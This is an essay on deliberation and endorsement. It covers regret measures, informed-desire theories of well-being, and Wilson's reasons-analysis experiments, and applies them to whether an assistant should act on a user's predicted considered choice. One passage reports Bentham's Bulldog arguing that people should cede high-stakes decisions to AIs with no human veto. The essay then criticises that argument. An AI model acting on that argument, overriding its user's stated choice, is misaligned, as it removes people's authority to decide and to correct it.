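# Do people endorse the choices they make after deliberating longer?

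## What it means to deliberate longer and to endorse a choice

Deliberation is conscious thinking about a choice before making it. People often choose differently when they get more time or information, or are asked to think again. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have run experiments on how deliberation changes choices and how people judge those choices later. The results are relevant to waiting periods and informed consent. More recently, they have also become relevant to how closely an assistant (an AI system that advises a person or acts on their behalf) should follow what its user says now.

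A teacher views two flats one morning. She wants the bright one near the centre and would sign for it immediately. This is her first choice, made without extra deliberation. But the letting agent has no appointment for a week. In that week she works out the commute and stands in the street at eleven at night to listen for noise. She then signs for the smaller, quieter flat, which is her considered choice. A year later, she tells a friend who asks that she is glad she chose it.

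That yes involves three separate questions: whether thinking changed her choice, whether she approves of the change, and whether the change was good for her. It is therefore not clearly a point in favour of thinking things over.

She cannot be sure that thinking changed anything, because the week also brought new facts (the noise, the commute) and gave the first impression time to fade. Researchers call her approval a year later endorsement, and people show it by keeping a choice, being satisfied with it or not regretting it. But she has lived in only one of the flats. Her approval could mean that she likes where she lives, that she would switch again, or only that she decided in a sensible way. She could also approve of a flat that is bad for her, if she never finds out that the bright one had half the heating bill. Shepherd (2022), in *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for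 research*, reviewed what makes a decision good when one person decides for another, and warns that low regret about medical choices can rest on a false view or a hope. A person can also choose well and be unhappy with the result, as she would be if a drummer she could not have known about moved in upstairs.

### How researchers get people to deliberate

One of the most common treatments is time pressure, which limits deliberation by giving people a short deadline, typically five or ten seconds. Researchers then compare their answers with those of people who had no deadline or who had to wait ten or twenty seconds before answering.

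A waiting period, an enforced delay between learning about a choice and getting to make it, works on a longer scale. Many US states impose one of up to 14 days on gun buyers. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) separated the effect of thinking from the effect of delay. Some participants learned about a choice between working now and working later, then waited an hour before making it. Others waited an hour without knowing what the choice would be. This second group chose much like people who had not waited at all, so an hour's wait does little unless people have something to think about. The two effects are harder to separate over a month, because people talk to friends and hear news in the meantime.

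Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, usually in a written sentence or more. This adds effort, but it also steers people toward considerations they can put into words, and may leave out others, such as a liking for the light in a room. Giving people more information is a separate intervention. Patient decision aids, for instance, explain the advantages and drawbacks of each option and usually include an exercise on what the patient values. *Improving treatment decision-making in bipolar II disorder* reports a randomised trial of an online aid of this kind. A patient who switches treatment after using one may have thought no longer than anybody else, and may have switched because she learned about a side effect.

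In other experiments, the researcher points out that several of a person's choices violate an axiom (a general rule of consistent choice, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C") and lets the person revise an earlier choice. The person learns something about their own choices, but may also infer that the researcher thinks they made a mistake. Group discussion exposes people to others' arguments and also makes them want to agree with the group.

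All these differ in kind, not only in amount. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, randomly assigned 3,667 people to 18 versions of a short test of reasoning puzzles. Deadlines lowered scores. Neither forced delays of ten or twenty seconds nor instructions to rely on reason changed scores compared with no treatment. Written justification raised them slightly, and training on common biases raised them most. The puzzles had right answers, unlike a choice of flat, so the ranking may not carry over to preferences. Still, we can infer little about the effect of a week of thought from a finding about deadlines, or about decision aids from a null result for a twenty-second pause.

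### How researchers measure endorsement

The simplest measure of endorsement is whether people keep a choice when they could reverse it. It needs no questionnaire, but people may keep a choice they don't approve of because changing it is hard. The teacher, for example, may stay because moving is expensive. If people can reverse a choice freely but get the offer only a minute later, they have experienced little that could inform a second judgement.

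A related measure is whether people go on using what they chose. In a well-known poster experiment, researchers asked students some weeks later whether the poster they had taken home was still on their wall. Such behaviour does not depend on how people like to describe themselves, but students may keep a poster up only because they have nothing better to hang.

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect and can be used even for choices people cannot undo. However, they reflect luck as well as judgement, and they are affected by choice-induced preference change, in which people like an option more because they chose it. A group can therefore be very satisfied with its choices even if it would have been just as satisfied with the opposite ones.

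Medical researchers mostly ask about regret. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, introduced a five-item questionnaire which is now the most widely used instrument for regret after health decisions. People rate their agreement with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret the choice, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. Each answer runs from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), with the scores for regret and harm reversed so that a higher number always means more regret. If $x_i$ is the answer to item $i$ after that reversal, the score is

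$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} 25\,(x_i - 1),$$

which runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

Suppose the teacher agrees, though not strongly, with the three favourable statements and disagrees, though not strongly, with the two unfavourable ones. Every $x_i$ is then 2, and her score is 25. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* classifies any score above 25 as high regret. A person who mildly approves of their choice on every item is therefore just below the "high" range, so a reported share of "high regret" patients can include many who are content overall.

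The total also combines different kinds of regret. Shepherd distinguishes process regret (I decided badly), option regret (I picked the wrong thing) and outcome regret (it turned out worse than the alternative would have). The item about harm is more about outcomes and the item about choosing again is more about the option, so you can't tell from a single score which kind a person had in mind. Regret also only partly overlaps with dissatisfaction. Brehaut and colleagues found correlations between −0.40 and −0.60 with satisfaction measures, so the two share between 16 and 36 per cent of their variance.

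Asking people about regret can itself cause it. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient in a breast cancer surgery project who came to feel regret because of the questions about it. What people regret also depends on how far back they look. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which people looking back over a week mostly regretted things they had done, while people looking back over a year more often named things they had failed to do. If deliberation makes people turn more offers down, it could look good after a week and poor after a year even if nothing else changed.

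Finally, researchers can ask people how one ought to choose, for example whether an important decision deserves long thought, or whether a considered choice should override a conflicting first choice. These questions measure what people think of deliberation in general. A person can believe in sleeping on decisions and still be happiest with a flat she took in ten minutes. Such beliefs also affect the other measures, because someone who thinks a home deserves a week of thought may rate a hasty choice lower even when nothing is wrong with the flat.

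### What a clean test needs

Hard choices take longer, so simply comparing people who decided slowly with people who decided quickly would be a misleading way to measure the effect of deliberation. Suppose a study asked a few hundred tenants how long they thought before signing a lease and how happy they are now. People decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the tenants who thought longest would tend to be those choosing between two almost equally attractive flats.

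Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how misleading this can be. They took data from 41 people choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later. Across all the questions, people took about as long to choose the $25 as to choose to wait. When the analysis included only questions on which the immediate $25 was attractive, choosing it was reliably faster, which would suggest that people take the money by instinct and need thought to wait. The difference disappeared once they allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. These decisions took only about a second. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* reports that people choosing between everyday activities, such as going to the park or doing the laundry, also took longer when they had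 rated the two alike.

The problem is worse for endorsement than for choice. Diotaiuti and colleagues note that regret is stronger when a better alternative comes easily to mind, and a choice between nearly equal options leaves such an alternative. Slow deciders could therefore report more regret even if thinking had helped every one of them. Regret also varied with decision style among the Italian students in that study, who answered about imagined everyday dilemmas. Those who favoured a rational style reported more regret, and those who favoured a spontaneous style reported less. Deliberating might explain this, but it might equally be that people who compare options carefully before a choice keep comparing them afterwards.

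Random assignment deals with this, because if a coin decides who gets the week, the two groups will on average have equally hard choices and equally fussy people. Researchers also have to choose the comparison group carefully. Isler and Yilmaz included a popular design in which people answer against a five-second deadline and then get at least ten seconds to "revise or confirm" the answer. Second answers were clearly better than first ones, but no better than those of people who took the test without time limits. The deadline had made the first answers worse, and the extra time only reversed that. Without the untreated group, the whole gap would have looked like a benefit of reflection.

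The choice also has to be real. People who know their answer has no consequences may use a shortcut to get through the task, and researchers can't ask someone who chose an imaginary flat what a year of living there was like.

The same person has to ask both groups the same questions after the same interval, with as few people as possible lost to follow-up. The later judgement should also be collected after any measure of how people felt while deciding, not at the same time. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients* found that cancer patients who felt more torn about a treatment device also regretted it more, but the researchers measured both feelings at one sitting after the device was in place, and they caution that the two questionnaires may partly record the same thing.

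Even a study that meets all these conditions can miss an effect, because longer deliberation may change only some people's choices. Suppose a week of thought changes one choice in five, and everyone who switches ends up 10 points lower on the regret scale than they would have been. The groups then differ by 2 points on average, which a small study will not detect. Dividing 2 by one fifth recovers the 10, but only if the week did not affect regret among people who would have taken the same flat anyway. That is doubtful, since having thought hard may itself be reassuring. The researcher also can't identify the switchers without knowing which flat the people given the week would have signed for on the Saturday. Asking them first would reveal this, but they might then stick to the choice they had stated.

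### Predicting the considered choice

Suppose the teacher has an assistant that can sign documents for her, and on the Saturday she tells it to take the bright flat. It could do as she says. It could work out that she would prefer the quiet one after a week, and either wait or take that one instead. Or it could ask her about the commute and the noise, then leave the decision to her.

The second course relies on an extrapolated preference, a prediction of what a person would want after more thought or information than they have had. This is close to the idea of informed preferences that the philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), where an AI system does what a person would want if they were rational and informed. The approach is appealing because of the faults in relying on observed behavior. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)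 describes an emerging consensus that clicks and choices are not a sufficient guide, because people may be misinformed, want things that harm them, or have adapted their wishes to poor circumstances. But somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. The main objection listed in *Position* (2024), a review of research on aligning AI with people, is that researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe.

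*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes both sides of this. It describes acceptable reliance on the assistant as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", but the same passage on helpfulness warns Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. A designer who has to apply both needs to know whether people come to endorse what they choose on reflection. If they don't, the assistant has no more reason to act on a perfect forecast of the teacher's considered choice than on the instruction she gave that Saturday.

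If people do endorse these choices, the reason still matters. The quiet flat may simply suit her better, and then an assistant that picked it for her would have helped her. But if she is content a year later largely because she spent the week thinking, an assistant that spares her that week also takes away what would have made her content. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system which only aims to satisfy expressed preferences cannot tell respecting people's agency from successfully shaping what they come to want. Her approval after a year with a persuasive assistant is therefore uncertain evidence, because the assistant has had enough time to partly shape it.

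## The case for acting on what people would choose after more thought

According to one view, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew enough and had thought it through. Her first choice is only evidence of that, and a helper who can tell that the evidence is misleading should go by the considered choice instead. Philosophers developed this idea long before anyone wanted to use it for assistants. They were trying to explain how people can be wrong about their own good if their own desires determine it.

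In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If getting what she wants were enough, the wedding would be good for her. But if her good had nothing to do with her desires, it might consist of things she would never care about. Looking to what she would want if she knew the relevant facts avoids both results, because she can be mistaken about the marriage while her good still depends on her own desires.

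### From informed desires to an ideal advisor

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person test a desire by repeatedly confronting it with the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and at a suitable time. Nobody tells her what she ought to value. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it survived. He asked for repetition and vividness because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. The teacher could have guessed on the Saturday that a flat near the centre would be noisy, but standing in the street at eleven at night is closer to what Brandt had in mind.

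The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction between the preferences people show in their behaviour and their "true preferences", which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He wanted social policy to serve the true preferences. The condition about state of mind matters because information alone may not be enough. A man who sells his house the week after his wife's death may know all the relevant facts about the house but be too distressed to choose rationally.

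Brandt and Harsanyi both ask what the informed person would want, and that can be useless as guidance. Someone who already knows everything has no wish to learn anything, but learning may still be good for the rest of us. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gets round this by turning the informed person into an advisor. Written as a procedure, his definition runs:

1. Start with the actual person, *A*, with her body, tastes, history and circumstances.
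2. Imagine *A+*, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in her reasoning about means and ends.
3. Ask *A+* what she would want herself to want if she were to find herself in *A*'s position. (What she wants for herself as *A+* doesn't matter.)
4. Rank the options by her answers. The higher an option comes, the better it is for *A*.
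5. Find the facts about *A* that *A+* relied on. Those facts make the option good for *A*, and the advice only reveals them.

Railton applies this to Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie can't tell from how he feels. He also knows that milk would upset Lonnie's stomach and worsen the dehydration, while clear fluids would soon help, though Lonnie would find them distasteful. If he were in Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would therefore want to want clear fluids rather than milk. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, and would be even if nobody had imagined Lonnie-Plus.

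A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids, and he perks up after drinking them, while Lonnie doesn't improve. Railton expects that, fairly generally, the closer people's wants are to what their informed selves would advise, the more satisfactory they should find their lives. Researchers can look for this pattern, so the theory is more than a definition.

### Normative preferences in economics

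Economists usually infer people's interests from their choices. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests.

Evidence that people's choices can differ from their interests comes from four American companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. It is hard to believe that the default changed how many employees would benefit from joining by that much.

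Choices over time can conflict even when nobody changes the default. Suppose a person gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now. An investment costs her 4 units of satisfaction and brings 6 units one period later. From a distance she halves both figures, but on the day she halves only the benefit:

$$\text{in advance: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(4)+\tfrac{1}{2}(6)=1, \qquad \text{on the day: } -4+\tfrac{1}{2}(6)=-1.$$

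She plans to invest and then doesn't. Her behaviour reveals two preferences, but not which one represents her interests. Harsanyi could say that she is in a better state of mind to judge when the cost isn't immediate. That is plausible for most savings decisions, but it is a further assumption about which state of mind should count, and it can't be derived from the numbers.

Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests: she accepted a default, the problem was complex, she had little experience with it, someone was marketing an option to her, and the costs and benefits came at different times. A child's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla shows none of these signs, but a tenant's choice of flat can easily show four.

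To find out what people's interests are, the economists look at real people choosing in better conditions rather than imagining someone with complete knowledge. One method is to make employees choose without a default, which produced enrolment rates between those of the two default systems. Another is to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and after paying a fee a person is a third less likely to pay it the next month, so the early fees look like mistakes. Researchers can also ask people whether they are happy with their choices. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed thought they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

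Choices people make after training in the subject also deserve more weight, but the training has to be substantial. Researchers used a two-page survey to teach older employees about their employer's matching contributions. These employees were passing up money they could have collected without risk, yet the survey did not lead those outside the plan to join. If someone's choice stays the same after such brief instruction, that is weak evidence that the choice reflected her interests.

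Still, Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". They want governments to advise people when several measures of normative preference agree, let them ignore the advice, and withdraw when the measures conflict. So someone can accept the whole theory of informed preferences and still oppose overriding people's choices to satisfy those preferences.

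### Giving the target to an AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that an AI far more capable than people should work out what they would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were and had developed further together, and should act where those wishes agree.

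How far the AI may act on an extrapolated preference depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, or how hard it would be to explain that preference to the person now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. He might need years of education to see the point of some other result, and a still more distant one would be incomprehensible to him. The AI should also be more cautious when its prediction is less certain or the person's wishes conflict. If the extrapolation is too chaotic overall, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

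This caution applies more strongly to doing things than to refraining from them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same rule, the teacher's assistant would need less evidence to put off signing for the bright flat than to sign for the quiet one, although somebody else may take the bright flat in the meantime.

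Yudkowsky gives ordinary helpers much less freedom. He thinks a person should never extrapolate for a friend beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. But Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between murder and a genie explaining why a wish is fatal, then granting it anyway. Today's assistants fall awkwardly between the friend and the genie. In his preferred outcome, even the very capable AI would set a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone, so his proposal is a weak precedent for an assistant that signs a different lease.

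In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that examine moral arguments and change their values in response. The blogger would wait until people have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and good at philosophy, and have watched them handle lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. If there are objective moral facts, the AIs would follow them. If there are none, they would act on a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. The compromise would be modeled on a parliament, where a theory that half of humanity would hold gets half the seats.

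Bentham's Bulldog argues against having AIs advise while people decide, because people would ignore the advice that mattered most, much as those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. On this view, giving people a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen agree on what it means to win, whereas people who reject the AIs' plan may disagree with its aim. If there are no moral facts, the AIs' greater skill doesn't settle that disagreement.

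The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you know further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you already have a reason to pursue it. The blogger compares this to being about to drink something poisoned. You would refuse the drink if you knew about the poison, so you have a reason to refuse it now. Whether the comparison holds depends on why what you would want if better informed gives you any reason to act.

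### Why correct a desire at all?

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks a person's good depends on her desires can explain why those desires need correcting. Changing the battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if desires make things good, an uninformed desire should do this just as well as an informed one.

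Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The woman wants a life with the man she imagines, but she can't have that life. He compares correcting such a desire to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the person cleanse their palate and varies the order of the flavours, without any prior view of which one they should prefer.

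This answers Enoch's objection, but it justifies less than people who hold the view often want. It supports giving the teacher an accurate idea of what living in each flat would be like. If she thinks for a week without changing her idea of either flat, it gives no reason to put extra weight on the choice she then makes.

### Can one mind compare every life?

In the 1990s Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati raised a different difficulty, which is that perhaps nobody could be *A+*. To know a life fully, the advisor has to know what it is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, a person can't try all her possible first kisses and pick the best, because after several of them no further kiss could feel like a first. Wiping her memory between them would help, but to compare them she would have to recover all the memories at once, and it is unclear why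 her reaction to that shock should guide anybody. Rosati stressed that a person's character limits what she can appreciate. An advisor able to feel the appeal of every possible life might no longer have much in common with the person she advises.

Railton's fifth step suggests one reply to the objection. If facts about *A* determine what is good for *A*, a general theory of how desires change with beliefs could in principle replace the imaginary advisor, though nobody has such a theory. A more modest reply is that most choices don't require an advisor who has lived every life. Lonnie-Plus needs to know about milk and dehydration. The teacher needs a fair idea of two flats, and knowing one doesn't stop her from understanding the other. The objection is therefore strongest where a choice would change the person making it, such as whether to have a child. Sobel, who helped to raise the objection,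 still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being available.

### Which presentation, and which procedure?

David Velleman objected to Brandt that there is no single correct way to present the facts, and this applies to small choices as well. Someone could give the teacher the noise level in decibels, play her a recording, or let her talk to the tenant who moved out because of the noise. All three are accurate, but she might want the bright flat after one and not after another. If she got all three, her choice might depend on their order. Railton admits that his account relies on the order of learning making no difference in the end, and calls this "a big 'if'".

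He also allows that an advisor may find several options equally good. A defender could extend this and say that, when fair presentations lead to different choices, each is good enough. That seems right, but it leaves the assistant with no single choice to aim at, and whoever decides how to present the options then determines which flat the person chooses.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, is drawn to the view but asks what makes one way of idealising a person the right one. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements reliably turns altruists into egoists, and you, an altruist, learn that it would convert you. Should your idealised self have read it? The novel looks like brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes, and no further fact about the novel settles which description is right.

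Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure for reflecting. Full information is the most natural standard, but a person with all the facts may still be torn between things she wants for their own sake. Her present opinions about how to reflect could decide, but she may be torn about those too, and this standard would make them the one thing she couldn't be wrong about. A third option is to use a procedure she would approve of after going through it. This standard is far too easy to satisfy, since a competent brainwasher would make sure that his victims approved of the treatment.

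The best reply is that the choice of procedure may not matter much, because most sensible procedures lead to similar results. Carlsmith accepts that this could be partly true. He doubts that many idealised versions of himself would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, however much they disagreed about everything else. Such agreement helps more to rule options out than to choose among the rest, which fits Yudkowsky's preference for restraint.

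But even if all of a person's idealised selves agreed, the person wouldn't be obliged to obey them. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that he could reject such a self. He treats what he would want under other conditions as one more fact to respond to, and his idealised selves as advisors he may or may not listen to.

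This freedom seems less attractive when the advisor corrects a mistake about means. Lonnie wants to feel better, Fred wants the diamond, and the person with the poisoned glass presumably wants to stay alive, so ignoring the advice would defeat a purpose they already have. The poisoned drink example becomes less relevant as advice moves from correcting such mistakes toward proposing new purposes. An assistant has a strong case for warning the teacher about noise if she has told it that she needs a quiet place to sleep, but a much weaker case for acting on a prediction that she would stop caring about light after enough reflection.

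### What the view needs to be true

Acting on this view requires three factual claims to be true. The first is that reflection changes choices in a consistent direction. If the teacher lived through the same week ten times, she should choose the same flat in most of them. If her choice depended on which friend she happened to meet on the Tuesday, she would have several possible considered choices, and there would be no reason to act on one rather than another. Psychologists who think that people construct preferences while answering a question expect something like this to happen often.

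People also have to approve of how their choices change. The definition doesn't require this, since Lonnie might drink the milk, feel awful and never find out why. But nobody can interview Lonnie-Plus, so the closest available evidence is the later judgement of real people who have learned more. Experiments that let people revise inconsistent choices partly test whether they approve, as do studies of satisfaction and regret.

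Finally, someone has to predict what people would choose after more thought, and the prediction has to be more accurate than it might seem. Suppose a week of thought would change one choice in five. An assistant that follows first choices will then match the considered choice 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that acts on its own forecasts instead has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to do better, unless it can tell which forecasts to trust and follow the first choice otherwise.

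## The case that analysing a choice can lead people away from what suits them

The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his collaborators argue that analysing a choice can lead people to a worse one. People often choose well on an impression they can't fully explain, and when they try to explain it they may talk themselves into something they like less. If so, the teacher's week of thought could lead her to the wrong flat, and even a perfect forecast of her considered choice would not help her. Her first choice would sometimes deserve more weight than her considered one, and an assistant that asked her to justify her choice could harm her.

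This contradicts a good deal of advice about decisions. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who held that people should always decide analytically and that those who don't are the most likely to regret their choices. Wilson's group thought that people who decide analytically would sometimes regret their choices more.

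### How giving reasons could change a preference

Wilson's explanation starts from the idea that people cannot observe everything that makes them like something. Suppose a woman likes a Monet painting as soon as she sees it. If somebody asks her why, she looks for reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. She may find it hard to say what is good about the painting as a whole, but easy to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. These remarks imply a lower opinion than she started with, so she lowers her opinion to match. If she then buys a poster, she may choose one of a different painting.

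The new opinion doesn't last. At home she doesn't go through her reasons every time she walks past the poster, so the features she named gradually stop mattering to her. She goes back to reacting to pictures as she always has, and may find that she doesn't much like the poster.

Wilson and his collaborators describe this as a temporary change in how much weight people give to each feature. Suppose the teacher scores the bright flat 9 for light and 4 for its commute, and the quiet flat 5 and 8. She normally gives light a weight of 70 per cent and the commute 30 per cent, so she prefers the bright flat, by 7.5 to 5.9. When she writes down her reasons, she can state the commute in minutes but has little to say about light. The weights swap, and she prefers the quiet flat, by 7.1 to 5.5. She signs for the quiet flat, but once she lives there her usual weights return and her rating of it falls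 to 5.9.

This is a loss only if the weights she normally uses suit her. Wilson and colleagues explicitly assume that people, left to themselves, often form preferences that satisfy them. But someone who has never lived above a bar might give noise too little weight until she moves in. The example also involves no new facts. The teacher learned something new about the flat when she stood in the street at eleven at night, and Wilson's explanation gives her no reason to distrust what she learned.

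Giving reasons should change a preference only if the reasons that come to mind conflict with the person's first reaction. There are few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, so the ones people give are probably the true ones. Someone who says they like a painting for its nice colours will go on liking it, even if the colours are not the real reason. Experts' preferences should also be less likely to change than beginners', because experts' beliefs about a subject tend to be consistent.

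More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than Wilson supposed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers worked out from these choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared those weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one sample and 0.86 in another, though only 0.57 when people chose between films. People also reported their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could estimate them.

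However, Morris and colleagues gave people the list of attributes, so nobody had to work out which features might matter. They also asked for the reports after the choices, so we don't know whether asking beforehand would have changed what people chose. Their findings make Wilson's explanation less plausible for a choice between two flats listed in a letting agent's table, but they are weaker evidence about a liking for the feel of a room.

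### Jams, courses and expert opinion

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared students' preferences with those of experts. In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and these students agreed less with trained tasters than the others did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book critical of such claims, gives the correlations with the tasters' ranking as 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons.

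In the second study, 243 students chose between college courses. One group analysed their reasons, while another rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew students' attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating every attribute pushed their judgements toward the middle, so that the courses looked more alike. If they are right, a long comparison table could mislead the teacher even if nobody asked her to give reasons for her choice.

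But agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of whether people chose what suits them. The "expert opinion" on the courses came from other students' evaluations, and a course that most students enjoy may bore someone with unusual interests. The problem is clearer with jam, since a person who prefers a jam that trained tasters dislike loses nothing by eating it. Two years later, Wilson and colleagues admitted that there are no grounds for criticising a person's choice as long as that person is happy with it.

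The critics also suspect that the jam study partly measured memory. According to The MIT Press Reader, most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to describe the flavours from memory. The five students who wrote about each jam right after tasting it agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the question. The students' ratings also matched their stated reasons very closely, perhaps because the students expected someone to check whether the two were consistent.

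### The poster experiment

The 1993 experiment used the choosers' own later judgement as the standard instead of the experts'. Wilson and colleagues recruited 43 women at the University of Virginia and showed each of them five posters. Two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had been much less popular: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break".

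A random half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their choice of university, their subject and their career plans. The experimenter told the women who gave reasons that they would not have to hand in what they wrote, and afterwards dropped the pages into a bin, which made the women less likely to try to look consistent later. Every woman then rated the posters on a scale from 1 to 9. Finally, the experimenter offered each woman any one poster as a surprise gift and left the room while the woman took a rolled-up copy.

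In the control group, 20 of 21 women took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 among those who had given reasons. The women who gave reasons also rated the Monet lower on average than the control group did (6.59 versus 7.48) and the balloon cartoon higher (6.17 versus 3.88).

The women's written reasons fit Wilson's explanation. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but not many more for liking each art poster (1.59 against 1.20). If they had reported the true causes of their liking, they should have given more reasons for liking the art posters, which the control group overwhelmingly preferred. The women also seem to have believed their reasons. An assistant judged from each woman's reasons how much she ought to like each poster, and these judgments had an average correlation of 0.93 with her own ratings.

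At the end of the semester, another experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, reached 40 of the women by phone. Most had chosen their poster an average of 25 days earlier. The first four women in each group had taken part the previous semester and waited about 188 days, but leaving them out barely changed the results. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, with 0 as the average for everyone in the study. The control group averaged 0.26 and the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 times in 100.

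Before taking their posters home, the women who gave reasons rated them slightly higher than the control group rated theirs. They therefore seem to have become less satisfied afterwards, even though choice-induced preference change should have made them more satisfied. The drop seemed larger among women who had taken few art courses. In that group, satisfaction averaged −0.54 for those who gave reasons and 0.21 for the controls, while the gap among women with more art education was only 0.16. This fits the prediction about experts, though the two drops did not differ significantly in a direct test.

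### Did the changed choice cause the drop?

The experiment is often cited as evidence that people who analyse their choices choose the wrong thing and regret it, but the averages for each group suggest something more complicated. The common interpretation requires the drop in satisfaction to come mainly from the women who took a humorous poster because they had given reasons.

| Poster taken | Control group | Gave reasons |
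|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.23 (19 women) | −0.10 (14 women) |
| Humorous | −0.17 (1 woman) | −0.45 (6 women) |

The six women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as Wilson's explanation predicts. But the 14 who gave reasons and took an art poster were also less satisfied than the women in the control group who took one. Because there were more of them, they account for slightly more than half of the gap in satisfaction between the women who gave reasons and the control group.

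Women chose their own posters, so this comparison is no longer random, and Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such small groups. Still, the most obvious bias would work in the other direction, because the women who took an art poster even after listing its faults presumably liked art posters most and should have been especially pleased with them later. There is also no sign that they had moved to a less suitable art poster, since nearly two-thirds of the women who took an art poster in each group chose the Monet.

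Some of the criticisms may have stayed in the women's minds. A woman who has written that the colours are dull may notice dull colours for weeks, whichever poster she took. Or giving reasons may have raised their expectations. The women who gave reasons and took an art poster had rated it 8.50 beforehand, against 7.85 in the control group, so they could be more easily disappointed. In either case, the harm would come from giving reasons. Following their first choice would not have prevented it, since they took an art poster, as most women did without analysis.

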